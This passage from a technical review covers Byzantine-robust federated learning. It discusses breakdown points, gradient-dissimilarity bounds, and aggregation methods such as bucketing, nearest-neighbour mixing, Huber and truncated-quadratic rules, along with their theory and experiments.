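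Both results show that no analysis can guarantee a lower floor if it uses only a rule's κ. The rules in these proofs are artificial, so the results don't show that the median or Krum has such a high floor. Ruan and colleagues also simulated an artificial rule of this kind in one dimension, with every client honest. The final error rose with B², and a larger κ reduced the range of B² over which training worked.

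### Whether attackers must also slow training down

The factor 1 − κB² affects the speed of training as well as the error floor. With 20 clients, four attackers, B² = 2 and the smallest possible κ, it equals 1/3, so the guarantee requires three times as many rounds as it would without attackers. Allouah and colleagues also saw a slowdown in their experiments, and left open whether it is unavoidable for every robust algorithm.

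No one appears to have proved since then that this slowdown is unavoidable. The lower bounds of Ruan and colleagues concern the error that remains after long training, not how fast an algorithm can reach it. One difficulty is that the server can undo the simplest attack by taking larger steps. If G = 0, that attack shortens the aggregate to 1 − B√κ times the true gradient without violating the robustness guarantee. A proof would need an attack that no choice of step size or algorithm can correct.

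Accelerated methods combine information from successive steps to converge in fewer rounds. Ordinary gradient descent needs a number of rounds proportional to L/μ, and accelerated methods reduce this to about its square root. If L/μ = 100, that is roughly 10 rounds instead of 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. Gaucher and colleagues proved that acceleration still works with Byzantine clients and reaches an error floor of the same order, but only if κB² is at most of order √(μ/L), or about 0.1 in this example. Ordinary gradient descent needs only κB² < 1. In their experiments with logistic regression on MNIST, the accelerated methods were likewise faster but tolerated fewer attackers. It is also unknown whether the stricter condition is necessary.

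### Estimating B

Anyone who wants to apply the breakdown point to a real problem needs a value for B. Allouah and colleagues give one for the case where each honest loss is convex and the honest average loss satisfies the PL condition. If θ\* is now the minimum of the honest average loss and L_max is the largest smoothness constant among the honest clients, the dissimilarity condition holds with

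G² = (2/(n − f)) · Σ ‖∇ℒᵢ(θ\*)‖² and B² = 2L_max/μ − 1.

The proof splits each client's gradient into its value at θ\* and its difference from that value. The values at θ\* determine G, and smoothness and the PL condition bound the differences. The resulting G² is at most twice the smallest possible value, because the honest variance at θ\* equals the average of ‖∇ℒᵢ(θ\*)‖².

This value of B² is large enough for the condition to hold, but a much smaller one may be too. Substituting it into 1/(2 + B²) gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 2L_max/μ), which cannot exceed one third because L_max is at least μ. For L_max/μ = 10, the threshold is below 5%. Yet if all the honest clients hold identical data, their gradients always agree, so B = 0 satisfies the condition and the breakdown point is one half. A threshold computed from this formula may therefore be far below the true breakdown point, especially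 when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others.

For clients with similar losses, Gaucher and colleagues have a better formula, B² = 2Δ²/μ², where Δ bounds the difference between the second derivatives of any two honest clients' losses. It gives B = 0 for identical clients. When the clients differ a lot, it can be worse than the other formula because it divides by μ². In linear regression, the second derivatives depend only on the clients' data, so B can be expressed in terms of that data.

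### Two experiments that changed at one quarter

Allouah and colleagues tested the breakdown point by training logistic regression on a tenth of MNIST, with ten honest clients, one for each digit, and between one and nine Byzantine clients that reversed the sign of their gradients. The server applied nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median. All four combinations failed to converge once more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine. The exact threshold could lie anywhere between 23% and 29%, because those are the fractions with three and four Byzantine clients.

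The older theory put the breakdown point at one half, so it could not explain this failure. The new theory can explain it if B² = 2, which gives a breakdown point of one quarter. But the experiment is weak evidence for the formula, because Allouah and colleagues did not measure B independently and then predict where training would fail. The experiment also tested only one attack and four aggregation rules, while the theorem concerns the worst case for every algorithm. Another algorithm might have trained successfully on these data with a larger fraction of sign-flipping clients.

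They did estimate G and B for the same task to compare the two kinds of error bound. They measured the honest variance and the mean gradient at 101 models on a straight line between the trained model and a very distant one. The uniform assumption requires G² to be at least the greatest variance on the line, while under (G, B)-dissimilarity, B can account for part of that variance. For each number of attackers, they chose the B that gave the smallest error bound. The bound from the uniform assumption was so much larger that it was useless in practice. Since they checked only one line, the true values of G and B could be larger than their estimates.

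One quarter also appeared in a test on least-squares regression, but there it was only the guarantee that failed. Twenty honest clients held one data point each, and Allouah and colleagues added between one and 19 Byzantine clients. They tried four attacks, including sign flipping and the mimic attack, against the trimmed mean with mixing. They then compared the excess loss after 40,000 steps with an upper bound of

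(3κ/μ) · (average of ‖∇ℒᵢ(θ\*)‖² over the honest clients),

using the largest ratio of squared error to variance that they had observed during training as κ. On a logarithmic scale the measured loss and the bound had similar shapes, and the bound was most reliable when there were few attackers. Beyond one quarter Byzantine, the bound was higher than the loss before any training, so even an untrained model would satisfy it.

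Allouah and colleagues attribute this to loose constants in the proof. Another of their runs on the same dataset supports that explanation, because training still converged under all four attacks when three of the ten clients (30%) were Byzantine. The two thresholds of one quarter are probably a coincidence, since training itself failed in the MNIST test, while only the bound became uninformative in the regression test.

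### Papers that report a zero optimality gap

The lower bound applies only when G > 0. Some papers prove that robust training can reach the exact optimum despite Byzantine clients, but their assumptions in effect set G to zero, so these results do not contradict the bound.

Zuo, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning Robust to Byzantine Attacks*, study a method in which each client takes several local steps and the server computes the geometric median of the resulting models. They prove that the excess loss, which they call the optimality gap, shrinks to zero as long as fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine. They assume that every client's expected gradient equals the gradient of the global loss, which is true of IID data, where G = B = 0. They also assume that the noise in each gradient is at most proportional to the length of the global gradient, so the noise vanishes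 at the optimum.

Under these assumptions, every honest client's local steps lead towards the same optimum. With a fifth of the clients Byzantine, the geometric median can multiply the squared distance to that optimum by up to about 7.1 in one round, so the clients must first take enough local steps to shrink it by a larger factor. An honest client could also reach the optimum alone by taking local steps and ignoring the server. The result is consistent with the lower bound, but it does not cover clients whose data differ.

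The same group proposes a second method, for non-IID data, in *Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning Employing Normalized Gradients on Non-IID Datasets* (Zuo, Fan and colleagues, 2024). The server rescales every gradient to length 1 and averages them, weighting each client by its amount of data. This takes as little computation as plain averaging, and a Byzantine client cannot gain influence by sending a long vector. The group proves that the gradient of the global loss approaches zero even for non-convex losses.

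Their assumption on the data concerns only the direction of the gradients. For every client and every model, the client's rescaled gradient must be within a distance D of the rescaled global gradient. If honest clients hold a share C of the data, the theorem also requires (2 − D²/2)C > 1. For C = 0.8, every honest client's gradient must therefore stay within about 75 degrees of the global gradient. Even with no attackers, the limit is 90 degrees.

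Near an optimum, this assumption is much stronger than the usual one, although Zuo and colleagues regard it as weaker because it ignores differences in gradient length. For example, two equally weighted honest clients with the losses ½θ² and ½(θ − 0.01)² have almost identical data, and G is only 0.005. But at θ = 0.004, the first client's gradient is 0.004 and the global gradient is −0.001. The assumption fails because these point in opposite directions.

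The same thing happens whenever a client's minimum is not also a stationary point of the global loss, at least if the client's loss curves upwards in every direction there. Around that minimum the client's gradient points in every direction, while the global gradient hardly changes, so somewhere nearby the two must point in opposite directions. For strongly convex losses, the assumption therefore requires all honest clients to share one minimum, though their data may still differ. The clients' gradients then all vanish at that minimum, as they do under interpolation, and G can be zero even if B is large.

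*Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) avoids the lower bound with a less restrictive assumption. Before aggregation, the server shortens the k longest gradients to the length of the next longest, where k is 2(f/n)(n − f) rounded down. With n = 20 clients and f = 4 attackers, it shortens the six longest to the length of the seventh. At least three of these seven come from honest clients, so after clipping no Byzantine vector is longer than the longest honest gradient.

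The improved guarantee holds if the honest gradients are bounded at the starting model, as they often are with standard initialisation methods. This condition rules out the most extreme versions of the three-group construction. As z moves further from 0, any starting model is far from at least one of 0 and z, so in at least one of the two cases the honest clients with curvature α start with very large gradients. If the starting model is arbitrary, the method has only the ordinary guarantee of robust gradient descent.

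## Linear regression with fresh data: where gradient dissimilarity comes from

*On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson, Gupta and Pinot, September 2026) derives G and B for regression from a statistical model of the clients' data.

*Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data* (2020) and *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning* (2020) used the same general idea earlier. They bound the spread of honest gradients by the spread of their expected values plus a sampling error of order √(d log(md)/m), for m samples per client and a model with d parameters. This gives a single fixed bound, like G. The 2026 analysis separates out the part that grows with the mean gradient, so it also gives a value for B.

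### Three sources of spread

Each honest client i has a true parameter θᵢ\*, a vector of d numbers, and its data follow

y = θᵢ\* · x + v,

where x is the input, y is the label and v is label noise with mean zero and variance σ². Label noise is the ordinary random error in honest labels. Unlike deliberately wrong labels, it averages out over many samples. In every round the client draws τ fresh samples and computes the gradient of its average squared error. The inputs have length at most R and are isotropic, meaning that the expected value of the matrix xxᵀ is the identity matrix I. (The paper also allows several labels per input.)

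With unlimited data, client i's gradient would be 2(θ − θᵢ\*) and the honest average gradient would be 2(θ − θ̄), where θ̄ is the mean of the honest clients' true parameters. The difference between them, 2(θ̄ − θᵢ\*), does not depend on θ, so B = 0 and G² = 2Γ, where Γ is the squared distance between two honest clients' true parameters, averaged over all pairs (including each client with itself).

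With only τ samples, the client has to use the sample average Σ̂ᵢ of xxᵀ instead of I. Its gradient then differs from the honest mean by

2(θ̄ − θᵢ\*) + (cᵢ − c̄) − (ξᵢ − ξ̄),

where cᵢ = 2(Σ̂ᵢ − I)(θ − θᵢ\*) is the sampling error in the covariance, ξᵢ = (2/τ) · Σ v x is the label noise summed over the client's samples, and the bars denote honest averages. The label noise does not depend on θ, so it adds to G². The covariance error grows as the model moves away from the true parameters, just as the mean gradient does, so it supplies B². Averaging over τ independent samples shrinks the squared size of both errors in proportion to 1/τ.

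The expected spread has an exact formula when each coordinate of x is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The table gives its value for 20 clients, 2 of them Byzantine, with d = 101, Γ = 1 and σ² = 1. The value of κ is 0.84, the trimmed mean's bound.

| Fresh samples τ | B² | κB² | G² from different parameters | G² from label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.4 | 8.0 | 20.9 | 38.2 |
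| 100 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 2.2 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 2.0 | 0.04 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With 10 samples per round, κB² is far above 1 and robust gradient descent has no guarantee. With 100 samples, κB² is just below 1. Beyond about 1,000 samples, more data hardly changes G², because nearly all of G² comes from real differences between the clients.

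### The burn-in

Toso and colleagues turn this into a convergence theorem for any (f, κ)-robust rule with f < n/2. Suppose the server takes steps of size ½ and every honest client draws at least

τ ≥ C · (R² + 1)² · max(1, κ + 1/(n − f)) · log(2(n − f)T(d + 1)/δ)

fresh samples per round, a requirement they call the burn-in. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of ‖∇ℒ(θₜ)‖² over T rounds is at most a constant times

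Δ₀/T + (κ + ω²/(n − f)) · Γ + (κ + 1/(n − f)) · R²σ² · (d + log(2(n − f)T/δ))/τ.

Here C is an unspecified constant, Δ₀ is the excess loss of the starting model, and ω² is the paper's bound on B², which is proportional to 1/τ. The terms with 1/(n − f) come from the honest clients' average, which is noisy even without attackers.

This replaces the condition κB² < 1 with a requirement on the amount of data, although the paper presents it as removing the condition. In the proof, the average squared gradient appears on both sides of an inequality, multiplied on the right by ω²(κ + 1/(n − f)). The burn-in makes that factor small enough to move the term to the left. A rule with a large κ needs more samples, but the argument works for any κ. For 20 clients and 2 attackers, the proved bounds on κ imply that the coordinate-wise median needs about five times the burn-in of the trimmed mean.

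The burn-in is probably much larger than necessary. Isotropy makes the expected value of ‖x‖² equal to d, so R² is at least d and the burn-in grows at least as fast as d². In the coin-toss example with T = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the burn-in is about 205,000·C samples per client per round, although 100 samples already bring the expected κB² below 1. Some of this gap is natural because the theorem covers every client and round at once. But the proof also bounds the variance of xxᵀ by (R² + 1)², where isotropy would give R² − 1. With the smaller bound, the same argument should give a burn-in proportional to d, or about 2,000·C samples here.

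### The floor that data cannot remove

As τ and T grow, every term vanishes except κΓ. The reason is clearest with unlimited data. A client that applied its own gradient with a step of ½ would land on its true parameter, since θ − ½ · 2(θ − θᵢ\*) = θᵢ\*. A round of training is therefore equivalent to each honest client sending its true parameter and the server robustly averaging what it receives. The squared distance from the result to θ̄ is at most κΓ/2, which is κ times the variance of the true parameters, so the squared gradient is at most 2κΓ. Further rounds give the server no new information about the honest clients.

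Better algorithms cannot avoid this floor either. With unlimited data, the clients' losses are the equal-curvature quadratics that Karimireddy and colleagues use to prove a lower bound of order (f/n)G². Rules with κ of order f/n therefore match the best possible error up to a constant factor.

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression*, prove a similar impossibility directly for regression slopes. Suppose clients report their slopes without sampling error. One client reports −a, another reports a, and the rest report 0. The server cannot tell which of the two unusual clients is honest, so any estimate can miss the honest mean by at least ‖a‖/(n − f). With one Byzantine client, this squared error is 1/(n − 2) times the honest variance, which is the smallest possible κ. They respond by assuming that all honest clients share one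 slope, so that Γ = 0, while their inputs, noise and intercepts may differ.

Even without attackers, one model cannot match clients with different true parameters. With unlimited data, the average squared distance from the best shared model to those parameters is Γ/2. In the example with κ = 0.84, two attackers can raise this average to at most 0.92Γ.

### Why the breakdown point still holds

The theorem holds for any fraction of attackers below one half. This is consistent with the breakdown point of 1/(2 + B²), because B is zero here apart from sampling error, which makes the breakdown point one half. The proof of the 1/(2 + B²) result requires honest losses with different curvatures, but here the curvatures are the same. In least-squares regression, the second derivative of a client's loss is twice the expected value of xxᵀ, which equals 2I for every client because the inputs are isotropic.

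Isotropy also excludes the two-client example that Allouah and colleagues used against the uniform bound G. In that example, one client's input is 1 and the other's is 0. Part of the improvement is over their formula for B, not their theorem, since the formula gives B² = 1 for isotropic regression with unlimited data, where the true value is 0.

### When clients' inputs differ

Isotropy is the assumption that matters most. Toso and colleagues note that whitening, which rescales the inputs by the inverse square root of their covariance, can produce it when the covariance is known. This works if all the clients have the same covariance. If their covariances differ, whitening each client separately transforms their true parameters differently. Suppose two clients both have the relationship y = x, but their inputs have variances 1 and 4. After whitening, their parameters are 1 and 2, so Γ is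 positive and the theorem gives a floor, even though the clients had the same parameter before whitening.

Without whitening, differences in covariance contribute to B, however much data the clients have. Suppose all honest clients share one true parameter and have a single input each, with variance sᵢ. Then with unlimited data

B² = (variance of the sᵢ)/(mean of the sᵢ)².

If 16 of 18 honest clients have inputs of variance 1 and the other two record theirs on a scale five times as large, B² is about 4.2. With two attackers, the trimmed mean then has a κB² of about 3.6, which no batch size can bring below 1.

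Wu and Shi show how an attacker can exploit such differences. Two honest clients share a minimum but have losses with curvatures 1 and 3, so at a distance e from the minimum their gradients are e and 3e. A single attacker can send any value in between, and the trimmed mean of the three will return it. As a remedy, each client divides its gradient by its own curvature (in higher dimensions, it multiplies the gradient by an approximate inverse of its second-derivative matrix), subtracts the result from the current model, and sends the updated model. For quadratic losses both honest clients then send the exact minimum, and for other smooth losses their errors are of order e².

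Unlike separate whitening, this does not change the clients' parameters. But if the true parameters differ across clients, the server estimates their plain average, which need not minimise the honest clients' average loss.

### Reusing the same data

Assuming fresh samples in every round is strange for federated learning, where a client such as a hospital trains on the records it already has. The assumption makes the proof easier because each round's samples are independent of the current model. Toso and colleagues leave fixed datasets to future work.

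For linear regression, a result from February 2026 already closes most of this gap. Gaucher and colleagues' formula, B² = 2Δ²/μ², applies to fixed datasets, where Δ bounds how far the clients' second derivatives differ. They show that when every client holds m independent samples from the same distribution, Δ shrinks as 1/√m, up to a logarithm, so B² shrinks as 1/m. They used this to speed up training. For least squares, the second derivatives depend only on the inputs, so this holds even if the clients' true parameters differ. Large enough datasets therefore ensure κB² < 1 without fresh samples, though the guarantee is for the loss on the clients' existing data. Clients could also split their data into a few batches and use each one once, because a step size of ½ gets close to the floor within a few rounds. The theorem's Δ₀/T term greatly overstates the number of rounds needed.

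*Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity* (Tian, Li and Avella Medina, 2026) also studies fixed datasets, a fraction f/n of which are corrupted. When estimating the mean of Gaussian data, the unavoidable error from corruption is of order (f/n)/√m, regardless of the dimension. But in the bound of Toso and colleagues, the squared error that attackers can cause by exploiting label noise grows at least as fast as d², because R² is at least d. How fast their noise term falls with τ is therefore more informative than its size.

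### Nonlinear models

The nonlinear theorem replaces θ · x with a function h_θ(x) with p parameters, such as a neural network. Γ becomes the average squared difference between two honest clients' true functions, and the floor is of order κJ²Γ, where J bounds the derivative of h_θ with respect to its parameters. The burn-in is now

τ ≥ C · (J²/μ) · (κ + 1/(n − f)) · (p + log(2(n − f)T/δ)).

Equal covariances are no longer enough, so Toso and colleagues assume that all honest clients' inputs have the same distribution. The part of the expected gradient that depends on the current model's predictions is then the same for every client and cancels when the server compares their gradients. This assumption rules out feature shift, such as one hospital seeing older patients than another. With feature shift, this part does not cancel, and extra data will not help.

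The theorem also requires the honest average loss to satisfy the PL condition. To support this for neural networks, the paper cites results on models with far more parameters than training examples. Those results fit poorly with a burn-in proportional to the number of parameters p. A network with a million parameters would need on the order of a million fresh samples per client per round, before the other factors are included.

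The paper has no experiments. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same four researchers from the same month, reports some. In its setting, clients share a nonlinear representation of the inputs, but each fits its own linear output layer. If one representation suits every client, the floor from differing parameters disappears. But the theorem again needs an upper limit on κ, and it remains open whether that limit is necessary. The theorem also assumes that training starts close to the true representation.

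They predicted exam scores, treating each of 139 schools as a client, with 20 honest and 5 Byzantine clients in each round. The server used nearest-neighbour mixing with Krum or the trimmed mean. With a single shared model, the mean squared error was 0.65 under the mimic attack and 0.76 to 0.77 under ALIE, an attack whose updates stay within the honest clients' normal variation. With separate output layers, the error was about 0.63 under both attacks. Separate layers would probably fit better even without attackers, so the stronger evidence of robustness is that changing the attack shifted the shared model's error by 0.11 or more but barely changed the error with separate layers.

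## Mixing updates before aggregation: bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

Robust rules fail on data split by class because honest updates differ so much that no single one represents the rest. One remedy is to average the updates in groups, which makes them more alike, and then apply the same rules. Karimireddy and colleagues group updates at random, while Allouah and colleagues group similar ones.

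### Bucketing

In each round the server shuffles the n updates, averages them in groups of s, and passes the averages to an ordinary aggregation rule such as the median.

This fixes the problem in the earlier example, where eleven clients send −1 and ten send +1. With s = 2, there are ten pairs and one client left over. Each pair averages to −1, 0 or 1. The median of the eleven resulting values is 0 unless every pair contains two equal numbers, which happens in about one shuffle in 1,400. The honest mean is −0.05, so a median of 0 reduces the error from 0.95 to 0.05.

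Choosing s involves a trade-off when some clients are Byzantine. The expected squared distance between two honest group averages is s times smaller than between two honest updates, but one Byzantine update spoils its whole group's average. With 20 clients, 2 of them Byzantine, and s = 2, the attackers land in different groups with probability 18/19 and spoil two of the ten averages, which raises the Byzantine fraction from 10% to 20%. For the median, the bound on κ then rises from 5.1 to 7.1, but it multiplies a variance about half as large. The expected squared error is therefore at most about 3.6 times the honest variance, compared with 5.1 times without grouping.

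With s = 4 there are five averages, of which the attackers can spoil two. With s = 5 they can spoil two of four, and no rule can cope with that. Karimireddy and colleagues make s as large as the rule allows, which is just under n/(2f) for the two medians and n/(4f) for Krum. The variance then falls in proportion to f/n, and so does the expected squared error. As attackers become rare, the error therefore vanishes, which it does not for these rules on their own. (Their bound for the coordinate-wise median also grows with the number of parameters d, probably because of how they measure the noise.)

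The guarantee holds on average over shuffles. An unlucky shuffle can group similar clients together, which leaves the variance unchanged while the share of corrupted inputs to the aggregator doubles. The server reshuffles every round, so a long training run will include some unlucky rounds.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

In nearest-neighbour mixing, the server replaces each update xᵢ with yᵢ, the average of the n − f updates nearest to xᵢ, including xᵢ itself. It then applies the aggregation rule to y₁, …, yₙ.

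Suppose again that five clients send 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, with f = 1. The four nearest updates to each of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are those same four, so mixing replaces each of them with their mean, 2.5. The update 100 becomes 27.25. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum now all return 2.5, which is the honest mean if the attacker sent 100. If an honest client sent 100 and the attacker sent 1, the ratio of squared error to variance is 0.35, close to the unavoidable minimum of 1/3.

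Allouah and colleagues prove that if a rule has robustness coefficient κ, mixing followed by that rule has a coefficient of at most

κ′ = 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1).

The argument is short. Let S be the set of honest clients and Nᵢ the set of clients whose updates form yᵢ, for an honest client i. Both sets have n − f members, so Nᵢ contains as many Byzantine clients as it leaves out honest ones, and there are at most f of each. Everything the two sets share cancels, which gives

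yᵢ − x̄ = (1/(n − f)) · [Σ (xⱼ − xᵢ) over Byzantine clients in Nᵢ − Σ (xⱼ − xᵢ) over honest clients outside Nᵢ].

A Byzantine update can enter Nᵢ only if it is at least as close to xᵢ as the honest updates left out. The squared distances in the first sum therefore add up to no more than those in the second. There are at most 2f terms in total, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, averaged over the honest clients, gives

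(1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖yᵢ − x̄‖² ≤ 8f/(n − f) · (variance of the honest updates).

The left side is the variance of the mixed honest updates plus the squared distance between their mean and x̄. The rule adds an error of up to κ times that variance, and combining this error with the squared distance gives the factor κ + 1.

Every step holds for any set of inputs, so the bound is deterministic and applies in every round, whatever the attackers send. If clients compute their gradients from random batches of data, the guarantee for the trained model again holds only in expectation. Clients can remove this randomness by computing gradients on all their data, but bucketing remains random even then.

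### κ and computing cost with and without mixing

The table gives the proved upper bounds on κ before and after nearest-neighbour mixing, all with two Byzantine clients. It also gives the order of magnitude of the computation each rule needs, excluding the mixing. The server computes the geometric median to accuracy ε.

| Rule | Cost alone | 20 clients | 100 clients | 1,000 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
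| Trimmed mean | dn log n | 0.84 → 1.6 | 0.13 → 0.18 | 0.012 → 0.016 |
| Coordinate-wise median | dn | 5.1 → 5.4 | 4.2 → 0.84 | 4.0 → 0.080 |
| Geometric median | dn + d/ε² | 5.1 → 5.4 | 4.2 → 0.84 | 4.0 → 0.080 |
| Krum | dn² | 6.6 → 6.7 | 5.9 → 1.1 | 5.8 → 0.11 |
| Best conceivable rule | – | 0.125 | 0.021 | 0.0020 |

With 1,000 clients, mixing lowers the bound for Krum and the medians by a factor of about 50. Mixing also improves Krum's actual κ, because Bareilles and colleagues show that without mixing it is at least (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2) for even n, which is 1 here.

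With 20 clients, mixing improves none of the bounds. Wang and colleagues give the condition for an improvement as f/n < κ/(8 + 9κ), where the right-hand side is always below one ninth. The trimmed mean never meets this condition because its κ is already of order f/n. Yet mixing greatly helped the trimmed mean in experiments. Allouah and colleagues suspect that analysing typical inputs instead of the worst case would explain why.

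Nearest-neighbour mixing takes on the order of dn² operations for n clients and d parameters, because the server has to compare every pair of updates. With 1,000 clients, that is about 500,000 pairs. Krum already makes these comparisons, but they add a lot of computation to the coordinate-wise median. Bucketing adds only about dn operations, and it reduces Krum's computation because replacing 20 updates with ten averages cuts the number of pairs to compare from 190 to 45. Both methods scale linearly with d, which matters more when a model has millions of parameters and only a few dozen clients.

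Nearest-neighbour mixing is still used. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) applies it before the two medians and the trimmed mean. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) extends the bound to the case where the server overestimates f, with a constant of 12 instead of 8.

### Tests under attack

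Allouah and colleagues compared the two methods on strongly non-IID MNIST under five attacks, with 17 clients, four of them Byzantine. Each client sent momentum instead of single gradients. The table shows each combination's highest test accuracy (%) during 800 rounds, averaged over five runs. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

| Rule | Mimic attack: alone / bucketing / mixing | Worst of five attacks: alone / bucketing / mixing |
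|---|---|---|
| Krum | 86.8 / 94.9 / 97.7 | 10.2 / 36.1 / 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 96.9 / 97.7 / 97.2 | 57.9 / 39.8 / 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 64.0 / 94.4 / 97.4 | 19.5 / 42.8 / 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 89.8 / 94.4 / 96.0 | 27.5 / 42.8 / 79.0 |

Bucketing works well against the mimic attack but much worse against attacks that exploit the larger share of averages containing adversarial updates. Under ALIE, bucketing lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92.0% to 39.8%, while nearest-neighbour mixing lowered it to 81.3%.

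The test is hard for bucketing because seventeen clients in pairs make nine groups, and four attackers can spoil four of them, just short of half. (The median and the trimmed mean have identical scores with bucketing for the same reason, because dropping the four largest and four smallest of nine values leaves the median.) But the choice of s recommended with the theorem is the largest possible, which always brings the share of spoiled groups close to the limit, and smaller groups would leave a larger margin but weaken the guarantee.

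Wang and colleagues found the same limit on MNIST with 20 clients. Rules with bucketing failed once more than four clients were Byzantine, although the same rules without bucketing still worked with six. When half the data was sorted by digit, nearest-neighbour mixing kept accuracy high even with nine Byzantine clients. Mixing failed when more than 80% of the data was sorted and 30% of the clients were Byzantine. With data this sorted, honest updates are so far apart that Byzantine ones more easily count as near neighbours.

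### The remaining gap to the ideal κ

A κ of order f/n is enough to give an error floor of the best possible order, but the breakdown point also depends on the constants. With 100 clients and B² = 2, the lower bound allows up to 24 attackers. The proved bounds guarantee training with one attacker for the median with mixing, four for the trimmed mean with mixing, and six for the trimmed mean alone.

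Gaucher and colleagues (2026) narrow this gap but do not close it. They generalise nearest-neighbour mixing with tools from robust gossip, in which clients average with their neighbours in a network without a server. One version reduces the factor from 8f/(n − f) to 4f/(n − f). With 20 clients and two attackers, this lowers the bound for the median with mixing from 5.4 to 2.7, so mixing now helps in this case.

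Their rule with κ = 2f/(n − 3f) does better without any mixing, and its guarantee covers 14 attackers in the example with 100 clients. Unlike ordinary centred clipping, it chooses the clipping radius from the data. In each iteration the server sorts the updates by their distance from the current guess, sets τ to the 2f-th largest distance, clips, and moves the guess. At least f of the 2f farthest updates are honest, which is enough to bound the attackers' pull by distances between honest updates and the guess. The squared error then satisfies

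new error ≤ 2f/(n − f) · (old error + honest variance).

For 20 clients and two attackers, each iteration reduces the effect of a bad starting guess by a factor of 4.5, and the error settles at or below 0.29 times the variance. When attackers are rare, this κ is about twice the ideal. The proof requires n > 3f, so it applies only when fewer than a third of the clients are Byzantine.

Bareilles and colleagues prove that a better analysis of MultiKrum could not close the gap, because MultiKrum's κ is at least 4f/(n − 2f) when n > 3f. In their example, f clients send −1, another f send slightly less than 1, and the rest send 0. MultiKrum selects the updates near 1 over those at −1 because they are slightly closer to the others, then averages them with the zeros. If the clients sending values near 1 are the attackers, the output is about f/(n − f), while the honest mean is −f/(n − f). Returning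 0 would halve the error and so quarter the squared error. The exact κ of the trimmed mean and the two medians remains open, and no one appears to have found a rule that attains f/(n − 2f).

### Centred clipping as Huber aggregation

The rule of Gaucher and colleagues is a form of Huber aggregation, a method from classical robust statistics. The server chooses the point v that minimises the sum of φ(‖xᵢ − v‖) over all clients, where

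φ(r) = r²/2 if r ≤ τ, and τr − τ²/2 if r > τ.

The Huber loss treats an update within the radius τ as the plain mean does, and an update beyond τ as the geometric median does. Each update therefore has the same pull on the estimate as in centred clipping, and Gaucher and colleagues note that each clipping step is a step of gradient descent on the Huber loss. In July 2026, Wang and colleagues gave a different proof of the equivalence. The equivalence applies when the server repeats the clipping with a suitable radius. A single step from a poor starting guess can end far from the Huber solution.

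Wang and colleagues also show that both methods are biased. A distant attacker never loses its pull of τ, so it shifts the result even when the server starts from the true honest mean. If τ has the value their theory prescribes and few enough clients are Byzantine, the squared error is

fΔ² / (n − (1 + Δ²)f) · (variance of the honest updates),

where Δ measures how well the attackers line up. It is 1 if they all pull in the same direction and 0 if their pulls cancel.

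With Δ = 1, the factor is f/(n − 2f), the smallest κ any rule can have. The bias is therefore no worse than the error that some set of updates would force on any rule. Clipping's main weakness is that it also makes this error when the attackers are easy to recognise. For the updates 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, Huber aggregation with the prescribed τ returns about 3.15, whereas discarding the 100 and averaging the rest gives 2.5.

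### The truncated-quadratic rule

Wang and colleagues therefore replace the Huber loss with a truncated-quadratic loss, which stays at τ²/2 beyond the radius. An update farther away than τ then has no pull at all. The server starts from a guess v and repeats

v ← v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v), summed over the updates within τ of v.

In the example this converges to 2.5. They prove the following bound on κ for both the truncated-quadratic rule and Huber aggregation, for any fraction δ = f/n below one half:

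κ ≤ 4δ / (1 − 2√(δ(1 − δ))).

For 20 clients and two attackers, the bound is 1.0, compared with 0.84 for the trimmed mean and 0.29 for the rule of Gaucher and colleagues. The bound is lower than the trimmed mean's only when fewer than about 5% of clients are Byzantine. The new rule has the best possible order of error, but its proved constants do not close the gap either.

The bound also assumes a radius that depends on the honest mean and variance, which the server does not know. In practice the server estimates them with the coordinate-wise median and the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median. In the MNIST tests this worked about as well as using the true values. But on class-split data, the estimates can fail in the same way as the median. In the ±1 example, the median absolute deviation is 0, the same value it would have if all the clients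 agreed.

The table shows test accuracy in per cent on MNIST with 20 clients, six of them Byzantine, and half the data sorted by digit. Under inner-product manipulation, the attackers send a multiple of the honest mean, here seven times as long.

| Attack | Huber | Truncated quadratic | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 96.6 | 96.6 | 94.6 |
| Label flipping | 96.5 | 96.6 | 94.6 |
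| Mimic | 96.3 | 95.0 | 92.4 |
| ALIE | 95.1 | 93.4 | 92.7 |
| Inner-product manipulation | 80.2 | 96.4 | 86.8 |
| Bit flipping | 9.8 | 95.4 | 91.1 |

The truncated-quadratic rule's accuracy never falls below 93%, while Huber aggregation does no better than guessing under bit flipping. On CIFAR-10, with 25 clients and four attackers, the truncated-quadratic rule's lowest accuracy across the six attacks was 68.2%, compared with 53.3% for the next best rule, the geometric median.

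These results are compatible with centred clipping's good scores in the tests by Karimireddy and colleagues, which had either no attackers or attackers who copied an honest client, so no message was larger than an honest one. Under the mimic attack and ALIE, Huber aggregation also beats the truncated-quadratic rule, and its lead under the mimic attack grows from 1.3 to 3 points when 70% of the data is sorted by digit. This is probably because the truncated-quadratic rule sometimes discards honest clients with unusual data, whereas clipping only limits their influence.

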